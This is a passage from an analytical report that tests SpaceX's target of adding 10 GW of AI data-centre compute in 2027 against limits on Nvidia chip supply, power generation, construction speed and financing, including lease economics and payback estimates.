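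No customer Nvidia has disclosed comes close to the share of its sales that Musk's target implies. EconoTimes' *One Direct Customer Accounted for 16% of Nvidia's Quarterly Sales* (2026) reports that the largest direct customer accounted for 16% of sales in the quarter to July, and the top three for 16, 15 and 13% over the first half of the fiscal year. Nvidia doesn't name these customers. Its direct customers are often server manufacturers that resell the chips in finished machines, so the percentages don't show how much any one data-centre owner bought.

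Nvidia's sales to all hyperscalers combined, a better comparison, came to $60.1 billion in the latest quarter. SpaceX would have to spend $62 billion to $100 billion in every quarter of 2027 to meet the target.

### Why Nvidia might favour SpaceX

Musk said on the August call that "our understanding with Nvidia is that we will receive a very significant percent" of its GPUs in 2027. He gave no number, and an "understanding" may be less than a contract. In her prepared remarks three weeks later, Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, gave volumes for Amazon and OpenAI but mentioned SpaceX's AI business only as an early buyer of Vera, Nvidia's server processor.

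Some independent evidence supports a large order. SemiAnalysis told its clients on 23 June, six weeks before Musk announced the target, that an extra order of 5 to 10 GW for 2027 was circulating among suppliers, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues. Musk therefore probably did not invent the figure on the call, but the low end of the range is half of what he promised in October.

Nvidia also has commercial reasons to favour SpaceX. Musk has committed to building exclusively on Nvidia, whereas Amazon and Google design accelerators that compete with Nvidia's. SpaceX also plans to have spare power and cooling, which would let it install chips as soon as they arrive. When chips are scarce, a supplier can favour such a customer over one whose building is late. Knuhtsen and colleagues have identified more than 9 GW of possible SpaceX capacity, though much of it is still unbuilt.

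SpaceX's recent purchases are the best evidence that it can get chips in bulk. In October, Musk reported a rate of 200,000 GB300s a month, though the actual rate that month was probably closer to 140,000. At the reported rate, each month's chips would cost about $10.5 billion, based on Nvidia's figure for Blackwell, and SpaceX would account for about a quarter of Nvidia's expected revenue in the current quarter. At about 2.1 kilowatts per chip, they would need 0.42 GW, so a full year of purchases would add 5 GW. To add 10 GW, SpaceX would have to double the reported rate in January and sustain it all year while switching to a new generation of chips.

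### Why 10 GW is probably too much

Nvidia has already promised large numbers of GPUs to other customers. Amazon is deploying an additional 2 million between August 2026 and July 2028, or about a million a year. SpaceX would want more than three times that annual number in 2027. OpenAI's 12 GW of existing and planned commitments run through 2030, and Nvidia is financially backing some of them, which gives it a further reason to deliver. Every major hyperscaler has also ordered Rubin GPUs.

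The amount left for other customers is an even bigger problem. If SpaceX paid the full Rubin price, everyone else would get $341 billion of Nvidia's products in the next fiscal year. They are getting at least $340 billion this year, and probably a good deal more, because SpaceX's total capital expenditure, including rockets and buildings, should be under $80 billion from April to December. Other customers' combined purchases would therefore have to stop growing or fall. Yet Nvidia expects the five largest hyperscalers to raise their capital expenditure from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027.

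At the Blackwell price, $491 billion would be left for other customers, whose purchases could still grow. But SpaceX would account for well over half of the $318 billion that Nvidia expects to add to its revenue.

A shortfall in memory could make the shortage worse, since Nvidia's forecast assumes that suppliers deliver what it has ordered. Supply could also exceed the forecast. Nvidia raised its growth forecast by five percentage points between August and November, but that increase is only about $21 billion, enough for half a gigawatt of Rubin chips.

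Nvidia has also changed chief executives since Musk described his understanding with the company. Jensen Huang resigned in November, and Kress, now interim chief executive, told investors that customers and suppliers were fully behind Nvidia. The change shouldn't affect signed orders, but it might affect an informal promise of priority.

Chip supply looks more consistent with SpaceX adding 5 to 7 GW in 2027. SpaceX would add 5 GW in a year at the pace Musk claimed in October, and that is also the low end of the order SemiAnalysis reported. The 7 GW figure assumes Musk gets 40% of Nvidia's racks, the top of Nomura's range. Nvidia's expected data-centre revenue is equivalent to sales of about 17 GW of Vera Rubin systems, and 40% of that is just under 7 GW. SpaceX could add more if it pays less than the standard price or takes more Blackwells, but to reach 10 GW it would need Nvidia to give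 it priority over nearly every other customer.

### Terafab

Terafab is Musk's attempt to get around these suppliers by making chips himself. Knuhtsen and colleagues describe it as a project of 100 million square feet and more than 10 GW in Grimes County, Texas. The gigawatt figure could refer to the electricity the site would use or the power its chips would draw, so it shouldn't be read as annual chip output.

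Terafab can't supply chips in time for the 2027 target. SpaceX said in October that it expected the factory to produce chips in volume in 2028, and Cape Fear Advisors estimates that this will start around the third quarter. If so, SpaceX would have nearly two years of output before July 2030, less the few months needed to package and install the last chips.

A delay would quickly use up that time. Volume production is planned for the third quarter of 2028, about 22 months after the October call. Musk's data-centre projects have taken roughly one and a half times as long as he planned. If Terafab did the same, volume production would start in mid-2029, leaving about a year. If it took twice as long, the first large batches would arrive in June 2030. A chip factory is much harder to build than a data centre, and Musk's companies have no record of running one at this scale.

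Finished processors would still need packaging and memory. Unless Terafab makes its own memory, SpaceX would have to buy it from the same three companies that supply Nvidia.

Musk doesn't need Terafab to reach 50 million H100e. That target takes about 5.7 million Rubins, less than two years' supply at the pace he has promised for 2027. Even at half that pace, SpaceX could buy enough from Nvidia by the first half of 2030. Terafab would matter more for the "billions" he mentioned in August 2025, which are far beyond what Nvidia could spare for one customer.

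The site may provide compute before it produces any chips. Citing a meeting between SpaceX representatives and county officials, Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the site to also include a data centre, which they think SpaceX will rent to other companies. Until the factory is running, that data centre would have to use chips from outside suppliers.

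## Testing the target against power and construction

Even if Nvidia delivered every chip on time, SpaceX would still need buildings to house them and electricity to run them. With the usual site overhead, 13 GW of nameplate compute requires 15.6 to 19.5 GW of facility power, including 12 to 15 GW for the 10 GW that Musk wants to add in 2027.

Memphis uses about 2 GW at its peak (Faisal, 2026, *SpaceX's Colossus 2 Is Plugging Into the TVA Grid*). The whole fleet would need eight to ten times that much power, or about twice the record demand of Arizona Public Service, a utility with about 1.5 million customers. That record is a little over 9 GW, judging by a comparison in Occhino's *Elon Musk's SpaceX is betting $74 billion on AI data centers* (2026).

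At full load, SpaceX's sites would use only 3 to 4% of average US electricity output. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that SpaceX's prospectus equates 100 GW with about a fifth of US electricity production in 2025, which implies an average output of about 500 GW.

The speed of the increase is more of a problem. *Point-by-Point Review*, a commentary on a Musk interview, puts growth in US generation at only about 0.3% a year from 2010 to 2023. That is about 1.5 GW of extra average output a year, so SpaceX's additions for 2027 alone could use up eight to ten years of growth at that rate. (Power companies build much more than 1.5 GW of new capacity each year, but some of it replaces old plants, and solar farms produce far less on average than their rated capacity.)

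### Grid, gas or batteries

SpaceX can wait for a grid connection or burn gas on site. Batteries help with either, but they only store electricity.

| Source | Time needed | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Over 8 years in PJM, the largest US grid region | Power lines, transformers, new power plants, regulators |
| On-site gas | About 5 months for 700 MW near Memphis | Turbine supply, pipelines, air permits, local opposition |
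| Batteries | Probably months | Need charging from the grid or from turbines |

Getting power from the grid is slow because a large customer may need new transmission lines and power plants as well as a connection. SpaceX's proposed Colossus 3 campus in Cochise County, Arizona, would draw up to 6 GW. To supply it, a nearby coal and gas plant would have to grow from about 1 GW to more than 6 GW, and SpaceX's application lists $3.6 billion of grid upgrades. State regulators must also approve the electricity contracts. *SpaceX Colossus 3 Named for 6 GW Cochise County Data Center* (Voltgrid News, 2026) cites a local radio report that gas turbines would power the campus until the utility could, but SpaceX hasn't confirmed this.

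Gas turbines are quicker if a company can get them. Musk has said that they are sold out through 2030 and that only three companies do the casting. On-site generation as a whole can't be sold out, since SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding orders for equipment to power AI data centres directly, including about 20 GW placed in the second quarter of 2026. Engines and fuel cells can do the same job, and OpenAI's campus in Shackelford County, Texas, will use engines. But SpaceX would need 12 to 15 GW in one year, or 16 to 20% of an order book that suppliers will presumably take several years to deliver.

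SpaceX's known turbine budget is far too small for 12 GW. In its prospectus, the company planned to spend $2.8 billion on gas turbines over three years, including $2 billion on mobile ones. SB Energy's plant for OpenAI in Ohio will cost about $3.3 billion per gigawatt if it supplies most of that project's 10 GW. Turbines alone cost less than a finished plant, but $2.8 billion still wouldn't buy close to 12 GW of them. SpaceX wrote the prospectus before Musk announced the 2027 target. To meet that target, it must have ordered or rented many more turbines since, or still has to.

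Turbines also need a gas pipeline with spare capacity. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect SpaceX to search the whole country for land with easy permitting and access to gas.

Batteries are useful because an AI cluster's power draw can jump or fall within seconds as thousands of chips start and stop work together, faster than a turbine can comfortably follow. They can also power a site for hours when the utility is short of power. A July satellite image showed 720 Tesla Megapacks, battery units the size of a shipping container, at the Memphis hub, according to Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center hub*. Faisal puts the storage at 3.3 gigawatt-hours, and in November Knuhtsen and colleagues reported that SpaceX was installing 5.9 gigawatt-hours. The larger figure would run Colossus 2 for less than three and a half hours at its estimated facility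 power of about 1.74 GW.

### The power plant at Southaven

Most of the power for Colossus 2 comes from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi. xAI bought a disused power station there in 2025 and filled it largely with rented turbines. One rental company, Solaris, expected to have just over 1.1 GW running for xAI by the second quarter of 2027, including some at Colossus 1. SpaceX passed that capacity by July 2026, when Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues counted 69 turbines at Southaven with a capacity of over 1.2 GW, up from 27 turbines and about 495 MW in February.

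That is an increase of about 140 MW a month. To power 10 GW of new compute in 2027, SpaceX would have to add 1,000 to 1,250 MW every month that year, seven to nine times as fast. It could build several plants at once, each at the Southaven pace, but each would need its own gas supply and permits.

The turbine count comes from satellite images, and Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) partly confirms it. The article cites messages between regulators and xAI showing that the company had installed 59 turbines for Colossus 2 without federal clean-air permits. The other ten in the satellite count may have had permits or arrived later.

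SpaceX built so quickly partly because it didn't wait for permits. Mississippi had let xAI run temporary turbines for up to 12 months without a permit. The US Environmental Protection Agency found that the company was breaking federal law, according to The Decoder, and the civil rights organisation NAACP sued. Campbell (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas turbines* that SpaceX said in July it would need a year to remove them all.

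Mississippi has also approved 41 permanent turbines at Southaven with a capacity of about 1.24 GW. If these replace the 69 temporary turbines, the site's capacity will hardly change rather than rise to 2.4 GW, although SpaceX could move the temporary units to other sites.

State regulators allege that SpaceX also started building a data centre in Southaven without the necessary water permits, according to Mississippi Today's *SpaceXAI Started Southaven Data Center Construction Without Water Permits, Mississippi Alleges* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *SpaceX AI in talks with Mississippi regulators over data center issues* that the company faces $6.1 million in fines, with penalties of up to $25,000 a day. The fines are unlikely to slow construction, since Google alone pays SpaceX $6.1 million for compute about every five hours. A court order to switch off turbines would be far more serious,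 and SpaceX says in its prospectus that an injunction or a revoked permit could hurt its AI business.

### The grid link at Colossus 2

On 29 November Musk posted that SpaceX was connecting Colossus 2 to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the region's public power company, at 500 kilovolts, and that this would provide "almost a gigawatt of additional power". That would power about 0.7 to 0.8 GW of compute.

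The near-gigawatt figure comes from Musk. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) points out that the only TVA approval reported for the site's owner, in August, was for "more than 100 megawatts". Faisal also mentions 300 MW of earlier approvals. Even if these are separate from the August approval, the total is less than half of what Musk announced, unless TVA approved far more than 100 MW in August.

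TVA has since announced the connection, according to IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026), which also attributes the near-gigawatt figure to Musk. The gas plant is to remain the main source of power while the grid's share gradually rises, so the full amount may not arrive at once. SpaceX has to build the lines and transformers itself and has published no schedule for them.

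Colossus 2 could use the extra power now. Its estimated 1.74 GW of facility power is well above the 1.2 GW of turbines counted in July plus the 160 MW or less that the local utility was supplying to both Memphis campuses. SpaceX may have added turbines since, the site may need less power for cooling than Epoch AI assumes, or the chips may rarely all run at full load.

### How fast the buildings go up

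MiniHard, the new building at Colossus 2, is a better guide to 2027 than SpaceX's earlier conversions because the company built it from the ground up. SemiAnalysis estimates that construction took about five months and expects Gun Range to take four months.

Reaching 10 GW would take 20 to 22 buildings of MiniHard's expected 450 to 500 MW. A team that finishes one every four or five months can complete two or three in a year, so SpaceX would need about eight under construction at any time to finish them all in a year. The 3.6 GW that Knuhtsen and colleagues found under construction in early November is roughly equal to eight MiniHards. If SpaceX can start a new building whenever it finishes one, it could build the shells for 10 GW.

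But the last of the eight sites would have to be started by about July 2027 to leave time for chips, and SpaceX would need enough electricians and pipefitters for all eight. Labour may already be a constraint. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of homes near Colossus 2, partly because of noise complaints and partly to house construction workers.

Local politics could delay new sites too. In November 2026, voters sided against data centres in 37 of the 38 local ballot contests with complete counts, Occhino reports. Texas's incoming governor has promised to freeze data-centre approvals. SpaceX received an air permit on 16 November for 35 turbines totalling 750 MW at its Starbase campus in the state. They could power 0.5 to 0.6 GW of compute, and the whole 2027 expansion would need 16 to 20 plants of that size.

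The Arizona campus is much larger, with up to nine buildings in four stages, according to ServerNews' *6 ГВт для ИИ в аризонских пустынях* (2026). County planners are due to vote on the campus on 9 December 2026, although the state's attorney general has asked them to wait. If they approve it in December, SpaceX could plausibly finish the first buildings in 2027, but it would need temporary turbines to power them.

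### SemiAnalysis's case that the plan is feasible

SemiAnalysis has made the most detailed case for SpaceX. In August, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues wrote that SpaceX was on track to build about 10 GW by the end of 2027. After assessing possible sites and tracking the gas equipment available each quarter from more than 30 suppliers, they concluded that SpaceX had enough options. By November, Knuhtsen and colleagues had identified over 9 GW of data-centre capacity, including the 3.6 GW under construction, and called the new 13 GW figure possible.

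They had found less power than that, just over 8 GW. They say this is because SpaceX builds so fast that they often can't identify a site's power supply until construction is under way. That is reasonable, given how quickly Southaven grew, but it means some of the sites have no known source of electricity.

If the 8 GW is generating capacity, it would run 5.3 to 6.7 GW of compute. Adding the 2.5 to 3 GW that SpaceX expects to have at the end of 2026 brings the total to about 8 to 10 GW. If the 8 GW includes the plants already running in Memphis, the total is 5.3 to 6.7 GW. Neither total reaches 13 GW, though SpaceX still has time to find more power, and the Arizona plan became public a few days after SemiAnalysis published its article.

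The evidence is strongest for what is already standing. Satellite images show turbines, batteries and building frames, and the Texas permit confirms SpaceX plans a large power plant at Starbase. Any capacity figure for an unfinished building is an estimate. The August list of sites was even more speculative because it included places that SemiAnalysis only suspected Musk might choose. A supplier having turbines available doesn't mean SpaceX has bought them.

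Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis describe Colossus 2 as adding nearly 2 GW in just under a year. Epoch AI estimates an increase of about 1 GW of IT power, or 1.4 GW of facility power, between October 2025 and late November 2026. SemiAnalysis may be counting buildings that don't have their chips yet.

SemiAnalysis also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it sells its data-centre and energy models to investors and other clients, and both articles advertise them. A striking forecast attracts subscribers, although the firm also suffers if its forecasts turn out badly wrong. It does have a good record on SpaceX, since it told clients about the possible chip order before Musk announced his target.

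Others are more cautious. Tom's Hardware summarised the November argument as doable "if the stars align". The investment bank Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX to have 8 GW in 2028 and 16 GW in 2030, according to NextBigFuture's *Morgan Stanley Agrees SpaceX Can Deploy 8 Gigawatts of AI Data Center*. On that forecast, SpaceX would still be well short of 13 GW a year after Musk's deadline. (NextBigFuture itself is more optimistic and considers the power problem solved.)

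The power identified so far would support at most 5 to 7 GW of new compute in 2027, about the same as the estimate from chip supply. Power seems the easier limit to raise during the year, because SpaceX can install turbines in months and use several kinds of generator, whereas it depends on Nvidia alone for chips.

### Why SpaceX wants more power than chips

Musk told analysts in August that SpaceX wanted far more power than its GPUs would need, because the GPUs are the expensive part. By Epoch AI's figures, servers and networking cost more than twice as much per gigawatt as land, buildings and utilities.

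SpaceX also loses rental income when chips sit idle. A gigawatt of Blackwells is about 480,000 GPUs, which would earn about $4 billion a month at the price Google pays. A three-month wait for electricity would therefore cost SpaceX around $12 billion in revenue, as much as it costs to build a spare gigawatt of powered space. This calculation depends on today's very high rents, and spare capacity would be a worse investment if they fell.

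The reserve also allows for late projects. If a quarter of the 20 GW that Musk now wants to add in 2027 is late, as he expected of his August plan, the rest can run 10 to 12.5 GW of new compute. That is just enough to meet the target, but only if the delays are mostly unrelated. Many of the sites will depend on the same turbine suppliers and the same legal arguments about temporary turbines, so a single shortage or court ruling could delay far more than a quarter.

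## Testing the target against capital

SpaceX would also have to pay for 10 GW of compute in a single year. Its entire AI build-out through September 2026 cost $58.8 billion, and the 2027 expansion would cost several times as much.

### What a gigawatt costs

Estimates of the cost of a gigawatt of AI compute range from $22.5 billion to $50 billion. The lowest comes from Cape Fear Advisors, which used SpaceX's forecast that it would spend at least $35 billion in the fourth quarter of 2026 and add at most 1.3 GW. AI accounted for about 84% of the company's capital expenditure in the third quarter. Applying that share to $35 billion and dividing by 1.3 GW gives roughly $22.5 billion per gigawatt.

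Cape Fear Advisors calculated an upper limit of $34.5 billion per gigawatt by dividing all of SpaceX's AI spending to date by the 1.7 GW installed in September. That overstates the cost of finished capacity, because some of the money went into sites still under construction. The lower figure understates the cost. SpaceX's unpaid bills grew by $5.0 billion in the third quarter, and capital expenditure leaves out $3.9 billion of equipment it received through leases and other financing in the first half of the year.

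Epoch AI's estimate of $35.8 billion for 946 MW at Colossus 2 comes from its flat rate of $38 billion per gigawatt, not from SpaceX's accounts. In SemiAnalysis, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues assumed a higher rate of $50 billion per gigawatt for SpaceX's 2027 expansion.

Most of the gap between the last two figures comes from the chips. Nvidia earns about $25 billion per gigawatt from Blackwell systems and $40 billion from Vera Rubin. Adding the $12 billion that Epoch AI allows for land, buildings and utilities gives $37 billion for Blackwell and $52 billion for Rubin, totals that are very close to the Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis figures. SpaceX's accounts so far mostly reflect Blackwell and older chips.

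SpaceX may also build more cheaply than others. Cape Fear Advisors' low figure is between a fifth and two-fifths below the $28 million to $37 million per megawatt it found at two specialist AI cloud companies, Nscale and CoreWeave. The firm considers this consistent with SpaceX's account of building fast and making some of its own power equipment, including cast turbine blades.

### Why $2.7 million per megawatt leaves out the chips

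PitchBook found a much lower figure in a deleted passage from a draft of SpaceX's prospectus, which put the cost of the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark. This figure appears to exclude the computers. It equals $2.7 billion per gigawatt, and Nvidia alone receives about nine times that for a gigawatt of Blackwell systems. The implied benchmark of about $11 million per megawatt is also close to Epoch AI's allowance for land, buildings and utilities without any computers.

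Epoch AI puts the full cost of the two clusters at $18.6 billion, which is about 15 months of rent at the $1.25 billion a month that Anthropic originally agreed to pay. PitchBook's figures suggested that SpaceX could recover its investment in under a month. At $2.7 million per megawatt, the clusters' roughly 420 MW of compute would cost about $1.1 billion. That calculation leaves out 220,000 GPUs and credits all of the rent to Colossus 2, although Anthropic was also renting the whole of Colossus 1.

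The $2.7 million is still useful as a construction cost. If SpaceX could repeat it, a gigawatt of Rubins would cost about $43 billion instead of $52 billion. That may be difficult, because SpaceX started with existing buildings in Memphis. It also rented many of its turbines, so it pays part of the cost of power later as rent.

### The bill for 10 GW and for 50 million H100e

| Basis | Cost per GW | Bill for 10 GW |
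|---|---|---|
| Cape Fear Advisors, low end | $22.5 billion | $225 billion |
| Cape Fear Advisors, high end | $34.5 billion | $345 billion |
| Epoch AI's flat rate | $38 billion | $380 billion |
| SemiAnalysis | $50 billion | $500 billion |

The most realistic cost estimate for 2027 is $400 billion to $500 billion, because most of the new chips will probably be Rubins. An all-Blackwell expansion would cost about $280 billion to $370 billion. Neither range includes the spare power that Musk wants. His 20 GW of new power and cooling could run 13 to 17 GW of compute, and at Epoch AI's rate the remaining 3 to 7 GW would add $36 billion to $84 billion.

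Fifty million H100e would take 42 to 43 GW of Blackwells, costing about $1.6 trillion at Epoch AI's rate. With Rubins, it would take 18 to 21 GW and cost $0.9 trillion to $1.05 trillion at SemiAnalysis's rate. Rubin cuts the power by more than half but the cost by only 35 to 45%, because Nvidia charges more per gigawatt for it.

### SpaceX's spending and its rivals'

Bavto compiled SpaceX's capital expenditure up to the first quarter of 2026. The later figures come from the company's results and its October forecast.

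| Period | Total | AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.4 billion | $0.5 billion |
| 2024 | $11.2 billion | $5.6 billion |
| 2025 | $20.7 billion | $12.7 billion |
| First quarter of 2026 | $10.1 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $18.4 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $19.6 billion | $16.4 billion |
| Fourth quarter of 2026, forecast | $35–40 billion | Not given |

In August, SpaceX expected to spend about as much in the fourth quarter as in the second. By October it had doubled that forecast, as EconoTimes' *SpaceX Plans $35 Billion to $40 Billion in Fourth-Quarter 2026 Spending* (2026) reports. Total spending for 2026 should be $83 billion to $88 billion. Spending $400 billion to $500 billion in 2027 would be around five times that, or an average of $100 billion to $125 billion a quarter.

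SpaceX plans to lease some of the chips, so its capital expenditure would not include the full cost of meeting the target. Anyone checking its progress in 2027 will have to add new leases to the reported spending.

Alphabet, which has a far larger business to pay for its chips, plans to spend about $200 billion in 2026. Nvidia estimates nearly $800 billion for the five largest hyperscalers, which leaves an average of about $150 billion each for the other four, presumably Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Nvidia's forecast for 2027 averages $260 billion per company, so SpaceX would have to spend at least one and a half times the hyperscaler average.

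Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected SpaceX to spend about as much in 2027 as Google or Amazon's cloud business, and called this unbelievable for a company so much less profitable. Even Alphabet can't cover its build-out from current income. Its free cash flow, the money left from operations after capital expenditure, recently fell to minus $9.1 billion despite a profit of $26.2 billion.

### Selling shares

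SpaceX's largest source of cash so far is its stock-market listing, which raised $85.7 billion after costs. SpaceX had $100 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June. At the end of September, it reported $51.3 billion in cash, excluding marketable securities. Fourth-quarter spending could use up most of that cash.

SpaceX could sell more shares. It had about 13.6 billion shares in October, which would be worth $1.8 trillion at the June offer price of $135. Raising another $100 billion at that price would take about 740 million new shares, a 5.5% increase. At half the price, it would take twice as many. SpaceX has also used shares to buy Cursor.

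A second sale could be expensive. Fortune (2026) reported that by early August the stock had fallen by about half from its June peak, and investors were bracing for insiders to start selling. The shares dropped another 6 to 8% after the second-quarter results, which an S&P Global analyst told Fortune (2026) was because AI spending was more than double what investors had expected. But *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026) found that analysts sharply raised their forecasts for both spending and earnings after the same results.

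### Issuing bonds

SpaceX also sold $25 billion of bonds after its listing, at an average interest rate of 5.855% and with an average term of 11.7 years. It used part of the proceeds to repay a $20 billion short-term loan, so the sale provided much less than $25 billion of new money. If the bonds covered the whole repayment, about $5 billion was left.

Borrowing for chips costs more. The most expensive of the original bonds paid 6.65%, but the most expensive slice of the chip financing that SpaceX arranged in October could cost as much as 8.75%, according to Hoffman's *AI fears add a 200-basis-point premium to SpaceX's debt* (2026). Some of that difference reflects the type of debt, since lenders who agree to be repaid last get a higher rate. But EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports $19.593 Billion in Third-Quarter Capital Spending* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that turbulence in the credit markets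 had reopened negotiations over the price.

An extra two percentage points of interest on $400 billion of debt would add $8 billion a year, which SpaceX could afford at today's rents. The greater danger is that lenders refuse to lend the money, or that borrowing so much makes SpaceX lose the investment-grade credit rating it has promised to keep. Many pension funds and insurers can hold only limited amounts of debt rated below investment grade.

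### Leasing the chips

Leasing lets SpaceX use chips without paying for them up front. xAI did this on a small scale in January 2026, when a fund managed by the investment firm Valor bought $5.4 billion of equipment, including GB200s, and leased it to xAI. Apollo led $3.5 billion of the financing (Apollo, 2026). The arrangement is a triple net lease, in which the tenant normally pays for insurance, taxes and upkeep as well as rent.

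The next deal was about ten times as large. On 20 November Apollo and Goldman Sachs set the terms of about $44 billion of debt to buy Vera Rubin chips for SpaceX, which they called the largest GPU financing so far. Lease payments are expected to start when the equipment arrives in the first half of 2027, according to Reuters' *Apollo, Goldman lead $44 billion SpaceX GPU debt financing* (2026). EconoTimes' *Apollo, Goldman Sachs Price Approximately $44 Billion in SpaceX GPU Notes* (2026) reports that the firms raised the total from an earlier $40.2 billion because investors wanted more than was on offer.

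Eleven days later SpaceX signed its equipment lease with an Apollo affiliate for up to $51.3 billion. This lease probably covers the same chips as the November debt, which was for chips that an Apollo affiliate would buy and lease to SpaceX. If so, adding the two amounts to get $95 billion would count most of the money twice, although EconoTimes' *SpaceX Secures Up to $51.3 Billion GPU Financing Deal* (2026) calls the lease another funding channel.

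At Nvidia's price for Vera Rubin systems, $51.3 billion buys about 1.3 GW. SpaceX would need nearly eight leases of that size to equip 10 GW. The first one sold easily, but lenders who already hold a lot of SpaceX debt may be reluctant to take on much more.

Lenders also have to decide who would repay them if the business went badly. Cape Fear Advisors argue that a credit rating on this kind of debt can be based on the borrower's finances, the contracts the chips will serve, or the supplier's credit. Customers can leave at short notice, so their contracts offer lenders little protection. Lenders would therefore have to rely on SpaceX's finances or on a guarantee from Nvidia, which is already a SpaceX shareholder.

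### Credit from Nvidia

Nvidia is trying to make such financing easier for the whole industry. In August it announced partnerships with Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR to raise over $500 billion for AI infrastructure. The compute will serve as collateral (Gillespie, 2026), so lenders could take the chips if a borrower stopped paying.

This would be enough for all of SpaceX's 2027 expansion if no one else used it, but Nvidia's other customers want it too. According to Nvidia, the money comes from third parties through independent financing platforms, not from Nvidia itself, and those third parties can turn a borrower down.

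Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expected Nvidia to let SpaceX pay less up front. They thought this was probably why SpaceX stopped considering AMD chips and Google's TPUs and committed to Nvidia alone. That is plausible, since Nvidia has backed OpenAI's Ohio campus with a guarantee of up to $105 billion, but it is still an inference. Under such an arrangement, a collapse in demand for compute would hurt both Nvidia's chip sales and its customers' ability to pay.

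### Operating cash and rent

SpaceX's existing businesses can't yet pay for much of the build-out. The investment site INDmoney calculated that in the first half of 2026, SpaceX's operations generated $3.47 billion in cash, while it spent $28.48 billion on capital assets. Operating cash covered 12% of that spending.

That share should rise quickly as rent from AI developers comes in. Anthropic and Google are due to pay roughly $4 billion a month, and a smaller developer, Reflection AI, pays $150 million a month, according to *Reflection AI Secures $6.3B SpaceX Compute Deal Using Nvidia GB300 Chips*. The total is about $50 billion a year, enough to buy roughly one gigawatt of Rubins. All three customers can leave on 90 days' notice once their initial terms end.

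SpaceX forecasts revenue of $33 billion to $37 billion for the first quarter of 2027, more than twice its revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In the second quarter of 2026, its adjusted earnings before interest, tax and depreciation were about 45% of revenue. At that margin, revenue of $35 billion a quarter would produce about $63 billion a year in earnings. That figure already includes rental income, which can't be counted again as a separate source of funds.

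The $51 billion lease and perhaps $25 billion of cash left at the end of 2026 bring the total to about $140 billion, plus marketable securities. That would pay for roughly 3 to 4 GW of Rubins. A 10 GW expansion would need another $260 billion to $360 billion from new borrowing, new shares or rent on chips that SpaceX hasn't installed yet.

### Can rent repay the chips within a year?

SpaceX says new compute pays for itself quickly enough to fund the next round. Its chief financial officer, Bret Johnsen, told analysts in August that new spending on compute was paying back in less than a year. He compared this spending to the cost of goods sold, which is what a business spends on stock it will soon sell.

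The Google contract supports Musk. At Google's price, a gigawatt of Blackwells brings in about $48 billion a year, enough to recover a cost of $38 billion in nine to ten months, before electricity and staff. Rubins cost more, at $43 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt, and Musk guesses they will rent for $30 billion to $50 billion per gigawatt a year, so payback would take between 10 and 20 months. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues use the same range of rents and conclude that SpaceX recovers its money in under a year, but with their own cost figure of $50 billion per gigawatt, payback takes exactly a year even at the highest rent.

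Google pays about $11.50 an hour for each GPU, nearly four times the $3 that SemiAnalysis uses as a conservative market rate. Developers pay this much because SpaceX can deliver a large cluster within three to five months and because they can earn even more from the chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that OpenAI or Anthropic can make over $100 billion a year from a gigawatt of GB300s by selling access to their models. The estimate comes from a simulation that uses current prices, and competition between developers could lower it.

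SpaceX's overall results don't yet show a one-year payback. Its AI segment had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, or about $30 billion a year, on $58.8 billion of cumulative investment. Even if all of that revenue were rent and running the chips cost nothing, recovering the investment would take about two years. This comparison is somewhat unfair to SpaceX, because some of the investment was in unfinished sites, Grok uses part of the fleet, and Google started paying the full rent only in October.

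The short notice period is a more serious objection. Three months' rent at Google's price covers about a third of the cost of a Blackwell cluster, and SpaceX has no guarantee that the customer will stay longer than that. Customers are also most likely to leave when they can find cheaper compute elsewhere, and SpaceX would then have to accept a lower price from the next customer.

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues present the notice period as an advantage because it lets a customer such as Microsoft rent at high prices with "zero balance sheet risk". But SpaceX takes on that risk, along with lease payments that probably last for years. They also point out that Microsoft has signed contracts for more than 10 GW elsewhere, mostly for late 2027 and 2028. Those data centres would open just as SpaceX finished its own expansion.

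Musk expects the shortage to last. He told analysts that memory production was growing by around 20% a year and demand by 200% or more, so prices should rise. If he is right, SpaceX could easily replace a departing tenant. Analyst Craig Moffett argued that the build-out would need customers beyond the technology sector, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). SpaceX's filing doesn't show how many such customers it has.

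### If rental prices halve

Suppose SpaceX adds 10 GW of Rubins at $50 billion per gigawatt and rents them for $40 billion per gigawatt a year, the middle of Musk's range. Assume that it finances all of them over five years at 8% interest, and that electricity, staff and repairs cost $2 billion per gigawatt a year. The annual payment on each gigawatt is then

$$\$50\text{ billion} \times \frac{0.08}{1 - 1.08^{-5}} = \$12.5\text{ billion}$$

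Including running costs, each gigawatt costs $14.5 billion a year whether or not anyone rents it. The last row of the table uses SemiAnalysis's market rate of $3 per GPU-hour, or about $12 billion per gigawatt a year.

| Annual rent per GW | Time to recover $50 billion | Share of the 10 GW that must be rented to cover costs |
|---|---|---|
| $40 billion | 16 months | 36% |
| $20 billion | 33 months | 73% |
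| $12 billion | 5 years | 121%, so SpaceX loses money even when full |

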